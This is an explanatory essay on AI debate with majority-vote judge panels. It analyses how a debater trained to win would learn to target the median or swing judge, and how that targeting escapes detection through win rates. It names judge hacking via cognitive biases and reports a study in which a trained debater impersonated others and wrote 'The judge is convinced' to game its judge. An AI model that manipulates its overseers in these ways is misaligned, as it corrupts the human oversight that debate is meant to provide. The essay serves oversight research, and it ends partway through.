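# Targeting the Median or Swing Judge When a Majority Decides an AI Debate

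## How a panel of judges decides an AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Researchers devised it for work that people cannot check unaided. Few people can tell whether a long proof or a large piece of software is sound, and in such cases training by human approval rewards whatever looks right. In a debate, a second AI system helps the judge because it is rewarded for exposing what is wrong with the first one's answer.

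Most of the literature describes debates with a single judge, but some researchers now propose a panel that decides by majority vote. To win, a debater (an AI system arguing one side) then needs more than half the votes, but it doesn't have to convince every judge or do well on average across the panel.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) laid out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the transcript and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, a developer can ask the model for an answer without holding a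 debate.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it until the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not list every consideration for and against the two places, but can follow this exchange. Irving and colleagues treat it as evidence about the whole tree of arguments the debaters might have had, because a strong debater would have taken a better branch if one existed.

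Debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and debaters should learn it in training. The 2018 paper offers some formal support, by analogy with complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, an amount of work that stays manageable as questions get bigger) can settle only fairly simple questions alone. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The paper also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the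 images.

The 2018 paper acknowledges that the claim needs empirical testing with people judging arguments in ordinary language. The best-known difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem. In versions of debate that break a question into parts, a dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that its opponent cannot find the flaw, even when it knows there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a protocol that mitigates this problem. Researchers have also begun training models with debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used it to train language models on mathematics, with another language model as judge.

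### Why add more judges

The case for panels starts from faults in the judge rather than faults in the arguments, such as obfuscation. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. The first remedy they listed was a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, raised the harder worry that people may keep making the same mistake on some topics or kinds of argument, however often someone corrects them.

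A mistake of that sort does more damage in a debate than in an ordinary survey. Asking again or asking more people averages out random errors, but a trained debater can search for systematic ones. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, points out that even if judges are wrong on only a tiny share of the questions people normally meet, skilled debaters could concentrate their disputes on that share.

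In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris (2026) also warns of debaters steering arguments towards the judge's blind spots. The talk offers a partial remedy called "debate-by-jury", in which several human judges oversee each debate. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but pooling their votes can amplify the error when they share a bias.

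The classical argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) states its assumptions: one answer is objectively correct, and independent jurors each pick it with probability above one half. Majority accuracy then rises with the size of the jury. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of five 68.3%. But if a debater steers the dispute to a point where each judge is right only 40% of the time, the larger panel is less accurate. A majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

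Correlation between judges' errors also makes extra judges redundant. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, reports that the variance of a panel's error scales as ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K, where K is the number of judges, ε is the probability that each one errs, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two. Doubling the panel halves the variance when ρ is zero, but the benefit of adding judges disappears as ρ approaches one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that one panel of nine language models carried about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above. The benefit of a jury depends on its members erring independently, and people from different walks of life may well do so more than language models trained on similar text.

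### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, and not every question put to a panel has one. Whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s is a factual question, so judges who disagree about it cannot both be right. Better evidence should bring them to agree, and an experimenter can check their verdicts against an answer key. Whether a city should ban private cars from its centre also depends on values. Two people can agree on every forecast about traffic and air quality and still vote opposite ways, because one cares more about clean air and the other about the freedom to drive.

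Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect disagreements of this second kind to persist even in reflective equilibrium, the state people would reach if they were free of their biases and had all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. They think individuals and cultures would still differ about which actions are good. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, likewise list biased judgement and "plural and contested values" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision.

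Remedies for judges' errors do not carry over to disagreements that come from differing commitments. *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, suggests pooling several people's ratings, weighting them by confidence and letting raters talk before they decide. It also assumes that the outputs have a quality that is knowable in theory. Without that assumption, pooling no longer cancels errors, since the judges may have made none. Weighting by confidence gives more influence to the people with the firmest commitments, which is a political choice more than a statistical correction.

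Irving and Askell suggest that when an AI system recognises that a question hinges on disagreement between people, it should choose an action that is reasonable on either view or hand the question back for further deliberation. But when a value question is put to a vote, a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to do either unless the judges choose to reward it.

Disagreement about values follows a pattern, though, and this matters most for a debater. On an obscure factual question, a judge hesitates mostly out of ignorance, and one who wavers over supersonic aircraft may be certain about exoplanets. But someone who puts personal freedom first on the car ban will probably lean the same way on parking charges and smoking in parks. If we rank the judges by how inclined they are to say yes on such questions of value, much of that order will persist from one debate to the next, so a debater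 can learn it in training.

A debater could learn what persuades the judges without detailed information about each one. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters could use information from past debates, and proposed training a model to predict the judges' verdicts so that it could stand in for them in most debates. Such a model would also capture some of what persuades the judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model judges that imitate people with particular demographic profiles and beliefs about COVID-19. These judges were built to improve oversight, but a debater could practise against similar ones.

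The line between factual and moral questions is blurred in practice. The claims in that study were factual, but some judges held strong prior beliefs about them, so a factual dispute can sort judges almost as durably as a moral one. Values are also less fixed than the car-ban example suggests. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues stress in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that values depend on context and change over time. The order of judges on a panel is probably stable enough to learn within one family of questions, but less reliable across families.

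### What a majority verdict rewards

A panel is the group of judges who vote on one debate, and its majority verdict is the answer that more than half of them vote for. The debater who argued for that answer gets the whole reward, whether the vote was unanimous or decided by one vote. For example, with panels of three, one argument might win three votes in half of its debates and one vote in the other half, while a second argument wins two votes every time. Both average two votes per debate, but the first wins only half of its debates and the second wins all of them, so training on majority verdicts will favour the second.

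A debater's reward could instead rise with the judge's stated confidence in its answer, as in the set-up Bowman described, where a judge who is 75% sure of an answer gives its defender a small positive reward. If that reward were averaged over a panel, a debater would gain by raising any judge's confidence, whereas a majority threshold makes some judges more valuable to persuade than others.

A debater facing such a threshold can still use a generic argument, one chosen because it persuades best on average, regardless of who is judging. In the car-ban debate, that might be the figures on air quality. The debater can also use targeting or tailoring, which are easily confused. Targeting is choosing whom to persuade. Tailoring is fitting a message to known traits of its reader, which political campaigns call microtargeting. A debater that decides to work on the one undecided judge is targeting.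 If it knows that this judge looks after a disabled parent and so devotes its statements to exemptions for disabled drivers, it is also tailoring. A debater can do one without the other. It might tailor a passage to each judge in turn, or aim the generic air-quality figures at one judge.

### Persuasion and exploitation

Tailoring an argument to a particular judge is not wrong in itself. The passport objection in the holiday example is tailored, since it would be irrelevant to a traveller with a valid passport. It matters to this traveller because it is true of them, even though the other debater has an answer to it. An undecided judge on a panel usually has a reason for being undecided, and a debater that finds and answers that reason has done what debate is supposed to do.

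One problem is judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors or biases rather than by having the better case. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges' verdicts moved towards whichever side used rhetoric designed to exploit common biases, whether or not that side was right. Targeting a swing judge makes hacking easier, because a debater that needs only one more vote has to find only one judge's weakness.

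The other form is honest. Suppose every statement in the car-ban debate is accurate, but all of them concern disabled drivers because the undecided judge cares about them. The shopkeeper and the cyclist on the panel vote as they would have anyway, and nobody addresses their concerns. The verdict is recorded as the panel's view, but training on it teaches the model what persuades people with a narrow range of opinions. If the developer recruited a varied panel to represent a range of values, much of that variety is wasted.

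Debate has a built-in defence against the first problem. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would come to convince judges by revealing subtle arguments and not by "misleading salesmanship", and they proposed instructing judges to punish misleading conduct once the opponent exposes it. This suggests a rough test, which counts an argument as persuasion if it still works after the judge has heard why the debater chose it, and as exploitation if it depends on the judge not noticing. A point about exemptions need not weaken when the judge learns that the debater raised it because the judge's father uses a wheelchair, but heavy jargon should lose its effect when the judge learns that the debater used it because the judge defers to experts.

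Neither the test nor the opposing debater prevents narrow arguments. Both debaters want the same undecided vote, so the second has as much reason as the first to talk about disabled drivers. On a factual question, an answer key would at least show whether the resulting verdicts were wrong. A value question has no answer key, and no one could tell from a panel's record of wins and losses that its verdicts followed one member's concerns.

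### The thesis and the existing experiments

A debater might target the median judge or a swing judge. The median judge is in the middle when the panel is ordered by how inclined each member is towards one answer. A swing judge is about equally likely to vote either way, and need not be the median. The thesis under test is that when a panel decides a contested value question by majority, a debater trained to win gains more by targeting one of these judges than by making the best generic argument.

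Published experiments on debate provide only indirect evidence about targeting the median or swing judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write that earlier experiments used a single judge per debate, and that nearly all of them used questions with a known answer. Their own study used panels of people and panels of language models, and voting after a debate improved the human panels' accuracy. But the questions concerned scientific and technological facts, and the debaters were not trained to win. They also never learned what the judges believed beforehand, so they had no basis for targeting a particular judge.

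## Which judge is worth persuading under majority rule

The idea that the person in the middle decides a majority vote comes from the study of committees. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved it in 1948 for options that lie along a single line, and the American economist Anthony Downs applied the same reasoning to political parties in 1957. For a panel of judges, Black's theorem shows when the median judge decides a debate. But the theorem treats preferences as fixed, while debaters try to change them, so it doesn't show how much a debater gains by trying to persuade that judge. Calculating the gain requires probabilities, and by that measure the median judge is often, but not always, the best one to persuade.

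### The median voter theorem

Suppose a committee of three must decide how many days a week to close a city centre to cars. The members' ideal choices are one, three and six days, and each member likes a proposal less the further it is from their ideal. Black called such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a member likes each option rises to one peak and falls on both sides.

Three days beats every other number in a straight vote. If the rival proposal is higher, the members who want one day and three days vote against it. If it is lower, the members who want three and six days vote against it. The argument works for any odd number of members, because the median member and everyone on the side away from the rival proposal form a majority.

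In *Duncan Black*, Aldrich sets out the assumptions behind the result. Members vote for whichever option they prefer, each vote compares two options, and anyone may propose anything, so somebody eventually proposes the median member's favourite. The members' preferences must also be single-peaked along the same line, a condition that fails more easily than it might seem. For example, someone who thinks a part-time ban would only confuse drivers might want the centre closed every day or never, and consider three days the worst choice. That preference has two peaks, and if enough members share it, the median option can lose.

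In Downs's version, two parties choose their positions only to win, and each voter picks the party with the nearer position. If one party proposes six days and the median voter wants three, the other can win by proposing five, and the first can then win by proposing four. Neither has a reason to stop until both propose three.

### From committees to judge panels

When a developer assigns the two answers, one debater must argue for the car ban and the other against it, so they cannot move towards the middle as Downs's parties do. But the theorem's logic still applies to the vote. Suppose the judges are ranked by how inclined they are to support the ban. If the median judge votes for it, so does everyone more inclined towards it, and the ban has a majority. The same reasoning shows that the ban loses if the median judge votes against it. The debater who persuades the median judge therefore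 wins, however large the panel is.

This holds only if the votes still follow the ranking after the debate. A debater might lose the median judge and still win if it has an argument that converts the panel's most hostile member. Aldrich remarks in a footnote that political campaigns try to persuade voters to share a candidate's favoured position, which is the kind of change that Black's theorem leaves out.

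Downs's reasoning applies more directly to the original version of AI debate, in which debaters choose their own answers. Suppose the question is how many days a week to close the centre, and each judge votes for the answer closer to their own. If the median judge prefers three days, a debater that answers "three" cannot lose to one that answers "five". Both debaters therefore do best by giving the median judge's preferred answer, and if the rules forbid them to give the same one, the second will choose something close to it. Training would then teach the model to recommend what the median judge prefers. That may be a reasonable compromise, but the model would have no incentive to mention that other judges wanted something very different.

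There is some evidence that language models choose their answers to suit a judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) asked models to pick one of two stances to defend, with the goal of convincing the judge. Sometimes the models also received a description of the judge. When the described judge disagreed with the stance a model had picked without a description, the model became significantly more likely to switch. The experiment used only one judge, so it could not show whether a model can identify the median judge on a divided panel. But it suggests that a model given the judges' views would use them to choose its stance before the debate began.

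### When judges disagree about more than one thing

Car bans can differ in how strict they are and how many drivers they exempt. A panel might compare a mild ban with some exemptions, a strict ban with few and a strict ban with many. A shopkeeper on the panel wants a mild ban and dislikes exemptions, so she ranks the mild ban first, the strict ban with few exemptions second and the one with many last. A cyclist wants a strict ban with few exemptions, would accept one with many, and likes the mild ban least. A carer wants generous exemptions above all, so he ranks the strict ban with many exemptions first, the mild ban second and the strict ban with few exemptions last.

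The shopkeeper and the carer prefer the mild ban to the strict ban with few exemptions. The shopkeeper and the cyclist prefer the strict ban with few exemptions to the strict ban with many. The cyclist and the carer prefer the strict ban with many exemptions to the mild ban. Whichever answer a debater gives, the opponent can therefore win two votes to one with another, so the panel has no median judge whose favourite is sure to win.

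Such cycles are normal. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that when options vary on several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. Norman Schofield proved a version of this result for a broader class of preferences. The exception is a panel whose members' ideal points balance almost perfectly around a centre. Aldrich reports that Black and the mathematician R. A. Newing had already found in 1951 that a stable majority choice is very rare even with only three voters and two dimensions.

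In practice, votes are less chaotic than these theorems suggest. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that majority votes move much more easily towards the centre of the members' views than away from it. Requiring more than a simple majority also makes votes more stable. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no rival can defeat the mean voter's favourite option if it needs 64% of the votes to do so.

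In AI debate, the theorem's failure matters most when debaters choose their answers. If the answers are fixed in advance, the panel makes only one comparison, and the judges can still be ranked by how far they lean towards one side. But the ranking depends on which considerations the judges have in mind, so a debater can partly choose its median judge by choosing what to talk about. If the debate is mostly about air quality, the carer might be in the middle, between a cyclist who supports the ban and a shopkeeper who opposes it. If it is mostly about deliveries and trade, the carer may have no objection, and the cyclist, who works as a courier, may become the undecided judge.

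### The chance that one vote decides

Black's theorem treats each vote as certain once the options are known. A debater usually faces judges whose votes are uncertain, some more likely to side with it than others, and must work out which judge to persuade a little more to most improve its chance of winning a majority.

Take a panel of 2r + 1 judges, so that r + 1 votes win. Judge i votes for the debater with probability p_i, independently of the others. If the other judges already give the debater at least r + 1 votes, it wins whatever judge i does. If they give it exactly r, they have split evenly and judge i decides. If they give it fewer, it loses. So:

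chance of winning = P(others give at least r + 1 votes) + p_i × P(others give exactly r votes)

The probability p_i appears only once, multiplied by judge i's pivot probability, which is the chance that the other judges split evenly. Raising p_i by ten percentage points therefore raises the chance of winning by ten points times the pivot probability. This is exact for a change of any size if the other judges' probabilities stay the same.

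The result is standard in probability theory. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) uses it in a proof of the Russo–Margulis lemma, which relates the chance of a collective outcome to the influence of each voter. The proof gives each voter a separate probability and takes the derivative with respect to each in turn. Political scientists use the same quantity. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) defines a voter's power as the effect on the outcome of changing that vote while the others stay constant.

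Pivot probability measures how much a change in a judge's vote is worth, but some judges are harder to move than others. An argument's strength can conveniently be measured by how much it changes a judge's log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Under Bayes' rule, evidence adds the same amount to the log-odds of everyone who interprets it the same way, whatever they believed before. Adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. This moves a judge at 50% to 73%, but a judge at 90% only to 96% and a judge at 10% only to 23%.

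For a small push, the change in probability equals p(1 − p) times the size of the push. This factor is the judge's responsiveness. It is highest, at 0.25, for a judge at even odds, and falls to 0.09 for one at either 90% or 10%. Multiplying it by the pivot probability gives the value of persuading that judge:

gain per unit of push = pivot probability × p(1 − p)

Gelman and colleagues expect political campaigns to follow a similar product, with spending proportional to the chance that a vote is decisive multiplied by the number of votes each unit of spending can change. The factor p(1 − p) reflects an assumption that undecided judges are the easiest to persuade, but an undecided judge can also be stubborn. Someone who has thought about car bans for years and still finds the arguments evenly balanced might barely respond to another argument.

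### Two panels of three

The numbers in the rest of this section are original calculations for invented panels, except where the text names a source. The table compares a balanced panel (one friendly, one undecided and one hostile judge) with a panel that leans against the debater.

| Panel | Probability of voting for the debater | Pivot probability | p(1 − p) | Gain per unit of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
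| Balanced | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.205 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Leaning against | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.062 |
| Leaning against | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.093 |
| Leaning against | 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.050 |

On the balanced panel, a judge decides the outcome when the other two disagree. For the undecided judge, the friendly judge votes for the debater and the hostile one against with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they do the reverse with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 0.82. For either of the other judges, the probability is only 0.5. The undecided judge is also the most responsive of the three, so a small push on that judge is worth about 4.6 times as much as the same push on either of the others. Pushing the undecided judge by a tenth of a unit raises the debater's chance of winning from 50% to about 52%.

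With a larger push, the friendly and hostile judges are no longer equally worth persuading. A full-unit push on the undecided judge raises the debater's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, compared with 7 for the hostile judge and 3 for the friendly one. The friendly judge was already almost certain to vote for the debater, so the push could raise that probability only slightly.

On the balanced panel, the undecided judge is both the median judge and a swing judge. On the panel that leans against the debater, the swing judge is the one at 0.6 and the median judge is the one at 0.2. The swing judge is the easiest to move, but their vote decides the verdict only if exactly one of the two sceptics supports the debater, which happens 26% of the time. The median judge's vote decides it 58% of the time. The debater will probably get the swing judge's vote but needs a second, which is most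 likely to come from the median judge. A push on the median judge is worth about one and a half times as much as a push on the swing judge, even though the median judge will probably still vote no.

A pivotal judge, by contrast, can be identified for certain only after the votes are in. When a panel of three votes two to one, both judges in the majority are pivotal, since either could have reversed the verdict by switching. The dissenter is not pivotal, and no judge is pivotal after a unanimous vote. The balanced panel splits two to one in 91% of debates, and the panel that leans against the debater does so in 70%.

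On a panel of three, the median judge is the best target for a small push whenever at least one judge leans each way. Suppose the judges' probabilities, from highest to lowest, are a, b and c, and the corresponding odds, p/(1 − p), are A, B and C. Pushing the median judge helps more than pushing the friendliest one if A × B is greater than C, and more than pushing the most hostile one if A is greater than B × C. Both conditions hold whenever a is above one half and c is below it.

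The swing judge can be the better target when the whole panel leans the same way. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, for example, the gains are about 0.061, 0.058 and 0.048, so the debater should work on the judge at 0.3. A debater this far behind needs two unlikely votes and can start with the easier one. However, a debater that always chose the median judge, here the one at 0.2, would lose little in this case.

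Real judges can be much more settled than these. Carro and colleagues built three-judge panels from a single language model and gave some judges a true background belief and others a false one. After reading the debate, judges with the true belief chose the correct answer 97% of the time, and judges with the false belief did so 4% of the time. If a panel had one of each and an undecided judge, a small push on the undecided judge would be worth 12 times as much as the same push on the judge at 4% and 16 times as much as on the judge at 97%.

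But those panels had no undecided judge. With two members at 97% and one at 4%, each of the two at 97% has a pivot probability of 0.93 but a gain of only 0.027 per unit, because neither is likely to change their mind. The 97% and 4% are averages over many debates, and the judges may have been less certain on some topics. Even so, they show that targeting a judge on a divided panel helps little unless the debater can change that judge's mind.

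### Larger panels and correlated votes

Each judge is less likely to be pivotal on a larger panel. If 2r + 1 judges vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either side, the probability that a given judge is pivotal is the number of ways to choose r judges from 2r, divided by 2^(2r). That gives 0.5 for a panel of three, 0.31 for seven and 0.08 for 101. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) shows that this probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the panel's size, so each judge is about half as likely to be pivotal on a panel four times as large.

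Targeting one judge helps a debater only when the judges differ in how they lean or how easily they change their minds. On a panel of seven with three firm supporters, three firm opponents and one undecided judge, the undecided judge decides nearly every debate. If all seven were undecided and equally easy to persuade, the debater would have no reason to single one out.

Judges who read the same transcript are unlikely to vote independently. If an argument impresses one judge, it will often impress others. Grimmett compares independent voting with two models in which all voters share a probability that varies from one vote to the next. In one, the shared probability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and the chance that a given voter is pivotal is 1/m on a panel of m. In the other, the shared probability is either one third or two thirds, so opinion always leans clearly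 one way, and the chance of being pivotal falls exponentially as the panel grows. Applying Grimmett's formulas to three panel sizes gives these pivot probabilities:

| Panel size | Independent and even | Shared probability, anywhere from 0 to 1 | Shared probability of one third or two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 101 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Real elections look more like the middle model than like independent coin flips. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) found from American and European results that the chance that one vote decides an election is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. The two models give enormously different chances for a large electorate, but on a panel of three it hardly matters which is right.

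Correlation between AI judges can be high enough to matter even on small panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes when choosing between two responses. The average correlation between errors was 0.56 for three leading models from different companies and 0.21 for ten judges built from smaller open-weight models. On a panel of three evenly undecided judges, the pivot probability is 0.5 × (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. A correlation of 0.21 would lower it from 0.5 to about 0.4, and a correlation of 0.56 would lower it to 0.22.

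Those correlations come from questions with a preferred answer and may not carry over to disputes about values. Human judges are probably more independent of one another than AI judges are. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimated that nine language models were equivalent to about two independent votes, and human annotators to between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. A human judge should therefore be pivotal more often than an AI judge on an otherwise similar panel of the same size.

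By contrast, when a developer recruits for diversity and chooses judges with opposing values, their votes on a value question tend to cancel out, so the judge between them becomes more likely to decide the verdict. This is why the middle judge on the balanced panel of three has a pivot probability of 0.82, compared with 0.5 if all three judges were undecided.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), an AI jury that scored debates between different models was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers took this disagreement as a sign that the jury was unreliable and did not base their main findings on it. The same disagreement would be useful to a debater, because a single judge's vote can change the result only when the panel is split.

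### How a reward for winning selects a target

So far, this section has assumed that the debater is given each judge's probability and calculates which judge to persuade. A trained debater can learn this without explicit planning, from only a reward for winning and enough debates.

The usual measure of success is the win rate, which *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defines as the share of debates in which the judge picks the debater's answer, averaged over both sides of each question. The same definition applies to a panel if its majority verdict replaces the single judge's choice.

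Suppose training slightly changes the debater's style, which slightly changes each judge's probability of voting for the debater. The win rate then changes by approximately the sum, over all judges, of each judge's pivot probability times the change in that judge's vote probability. Training that follows the gradient of the win rate therefore weights each judge by pivot probability. The debater doesn't need to identify a target judge or have any concept of one, because styles that move the pivotal judges win more often and training reinforces them.

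Suppose a debater facing the balanced panel has two possible arguments. A generic argument moves all three judges a tenth of a unit toward the debater's side. A narrower one moves the undecided judge two tenths toward that side but moves each of the others a tenth away, so its average effect is zero. The generic argument wins more votes on average, but the narrower one raises the chance of winning the debate slightly more, from 50% to 53.2%, compared with 52.9% for the generic argument.

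The difference between these two arguments is tiny, and a debater would learn it slowly. Even a gap between win rates of 53% and 50% takes about 2,200 debates with each argument to reach two standard errors. Training can pool evidence across many similar questions, and a simulated panel can easily judge thousands of debates. With human judges, such small advantages might never be detectable, whereas an argument that moves the undecided judge by a full unit would have a detectable effect after a few dozen debates.

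There is evidence that training on verdicts finds whatever moves a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues trained a debater to argue before a weakened judge without any reply. The debater learned to impersonate others and to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced", though nobody had told it that the judge was vulnerable to such remarks. The experiment used a single AI judge with a general weakness, so it doesn't show whether training can distinguish between members of a panel.

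If the same people judge every training debate, the debater needs no information about them to target the swing judge, because habits that persuade the judges who are usually in the middle will win debates and training will reinforce them. If the panel changes from one debate to the next, the debater needs some clue in its input about who is judging, such as a profile, a record of past votes or the judges' questions during the debate. It must also be able to guess how the judges lean on the question being debated. Without any of this, the debater can still learn which kinds of people are most often pivotal in the developer's pool of judges, but it cannot adapt to a particular panel.

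Seeing individual votes, rather than only the verdict, would make learning much faster and targeting easier to plan. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) gives a version of the Russo–Margulis formula that uses the covariance between each vote and the outcome. For independent judges, the covariance between a judge's vote and the verdict equals the pivot probability times p(1 − p), which is the gain per unit of push. This covariance is 0.205 for the undecided judge on the balanced panel and 0.045 for each of the others. Anyone with a long enough record of votes on similar questions could estimate these numbers without knowing anything else about the judges.

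Correlated votes make such records misleading. Grimmett distinguishes a voter's absolute influence from their conditional influence. Absolute influence is the chance that changing this vote alone would change the outcome, while conditional influence is how much the chance of a yes verdict differs between when the voter says yes and when they say no. On a panel of 101 judges whose shared probability of voting yes can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a judge's conditional influence is about 0.5, but their absolute influence is only about 0.01. The judge's vote is a good guide to the verdict because everyone responds to the same arguments, but it rarely decides the verdict. A debater that chose its target from voting records could therefore mistake a typical judge for a pivotal one. Training by trial and error is less prone to this mistake because it reinforces the arguments that win.

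### Two debaters and one pivotal judge

The gain from persuading a judge is the same for both debaters. If a judge votes for one debater with probability 0.2, they vote for the other with probability 0.8, and p(1 − p) is 0.16 either way. The chance that the remaining judges split evenly is also the same for both. So on the panel that leans against one debater, the other debater also gains most from persuading the median judge, whose support it already has and must keep.

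If both debaters push this judge equally hard in opposite directions, the pushes cancel and their chances of winning don't change. But if only one of them stops targeting this judge, that debater becomes less likely to win. Suppose each debater has one unit of push to use on the balanced panel. If both use all of it on the undecided judge, each wins half the time. If one debater instead spreads its unit evenly over the three judges, its opponent wins 60% of the time.

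Gelman and colleagues add a similar caution to their account of campaign spending, since both sides choose where to spend. Economists have modelled such contests between strategic persuaders in detail. The two sides' efforts need not cancel exactly, because one answer may have better arguments for persuading the pivotal judge. On a factual question, the hope behind AI debate is that this will be the true answer. On a value question, the advantage may depend on which side happens to have an argument about what that judge cares about.

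Offsetting also makes targeting hard to detect. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* points out that when a model debates a copy of itself, its overall win rate is 50% by construction. The rate is the same whether the copies argue to the whole panel or to one judge, so a developer who watches only the win rate won't see the model learning to target. To detect targeting, the developer would have to match the trained debater against one that uses only generic arguments, or compare how far each judge's opinion moves during the debate.

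## Economic models of persuading a group that votes

The calculations so far assume that an argument moves each judge's opinion in the debater's favour. Economists usually assume instead that a judge knows what the persuader wants and how the persuader selects evidence, and corrects for both. A persuader cannot raise such a judge's confidence on average. The persuader can still win more votes than a full and honest account would win, but the median judge is then the right target only under fairly narrow conditions.

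### How slanted evidence persuades a careful judge

Most of this work uses the framework from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009). A sender decides in advance how to investigate a question and commits to reporting whatever the investigation finds. The receiver knows how the investigation works, updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and acts.

*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives the example of a government that wants to ban cars on certain days of the year. Two of three committee members must approve. They think there is a 30% chance that the ban would benefit society, and each will vote for it if that chance reaches 50%. Without further evidence, they all vote no. If the government commissions a study that always reveals the truth, the ban passes 30% of the time.

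The government can do better with a slanted study. Suppose the study always reports a benefit when there is one, and also reports a benefit in three sevenths of the cases where the ban would do harm. Out of 100 cases overall, 30 favourable reports are true and 30 are false, so a favourable report is right half the time. That is just enough to win the members' votes, and the ban passes 60% of the time. The members know the study is slanted and are still right to follow it.

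The members' belief rises to 50% after a favourable report and falls to zero after an unfavourable one, which still averages out at the original 30%. The government gains by raising their belief just enough for them to vote yes, as often as it can. A debater facing judges like these would gain by controlling what they find out, since they would discount any added confidence in how it argues.

### When the median judge is the right target

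The simplest case with several voters supports the advice to aim at the median. In *Discriminatory Persuasion* (Chan, Li and Wang, 2015), a proposal is either good or bad, and every voter wants to adopt it only if it is good, but voters differ in how sure they need to be. Suppose three judges start 50% sure that the proposal is good and need to be 67%, 75% and 80% sure to vote for it. If they all see the same evidence, whatever convinces the second judge also convinces the first, and two votes are enough. The sender therefore supplies just enough evidence to bring the second judge to 75%. By the paper's formula, a bad proposal then passes a third of the time and a good one always passes.

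Targeting the median judge applies the median voter theorem to evidence instead of policies. It depends on all the judges seeing the same message and the message shifting their views in the same direction.

### A different majority each time

On questions of value, the same fact often moves people in opposite directions. *Persuading voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows how a sender can use this even when everyone sees the same message. Its example has three voters and three equally likely states of the world, and it easily applies to a car ban.

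Suppose one judge lives in each of three neighbourhoods. A ban would help one neighbourhood and burden the other two, but nobody knows which one it would help. A judge gains 1.1 if the ban helps their neighbourhood and loses 1 otherwise. Each judge's expected result is (1.1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.3, so all three vote no. If a study shows which neighbourhood would benefit, the judges from the other two still vote no and the ban fails.

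But suppose the study names only one neighbourhood that the ban will not help. The judges from the other two now each have an even chance of gaining, which is worth 0.05 to them, and they both vote yes. The ban passes by two votes to one whatever the truth is, and every judge is worse off on average than if the group had rejected it. The sender wins over a different pair of judges depending on the facts, so it has no fixed target, and no judge is the median in any useful sense.

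Alonso and Câmara prove that the result can also occur without conflicting interests, when the judges rank the possible outcomes in the same order and would all vote the same way if they knew the truth. The table gives an invented example.

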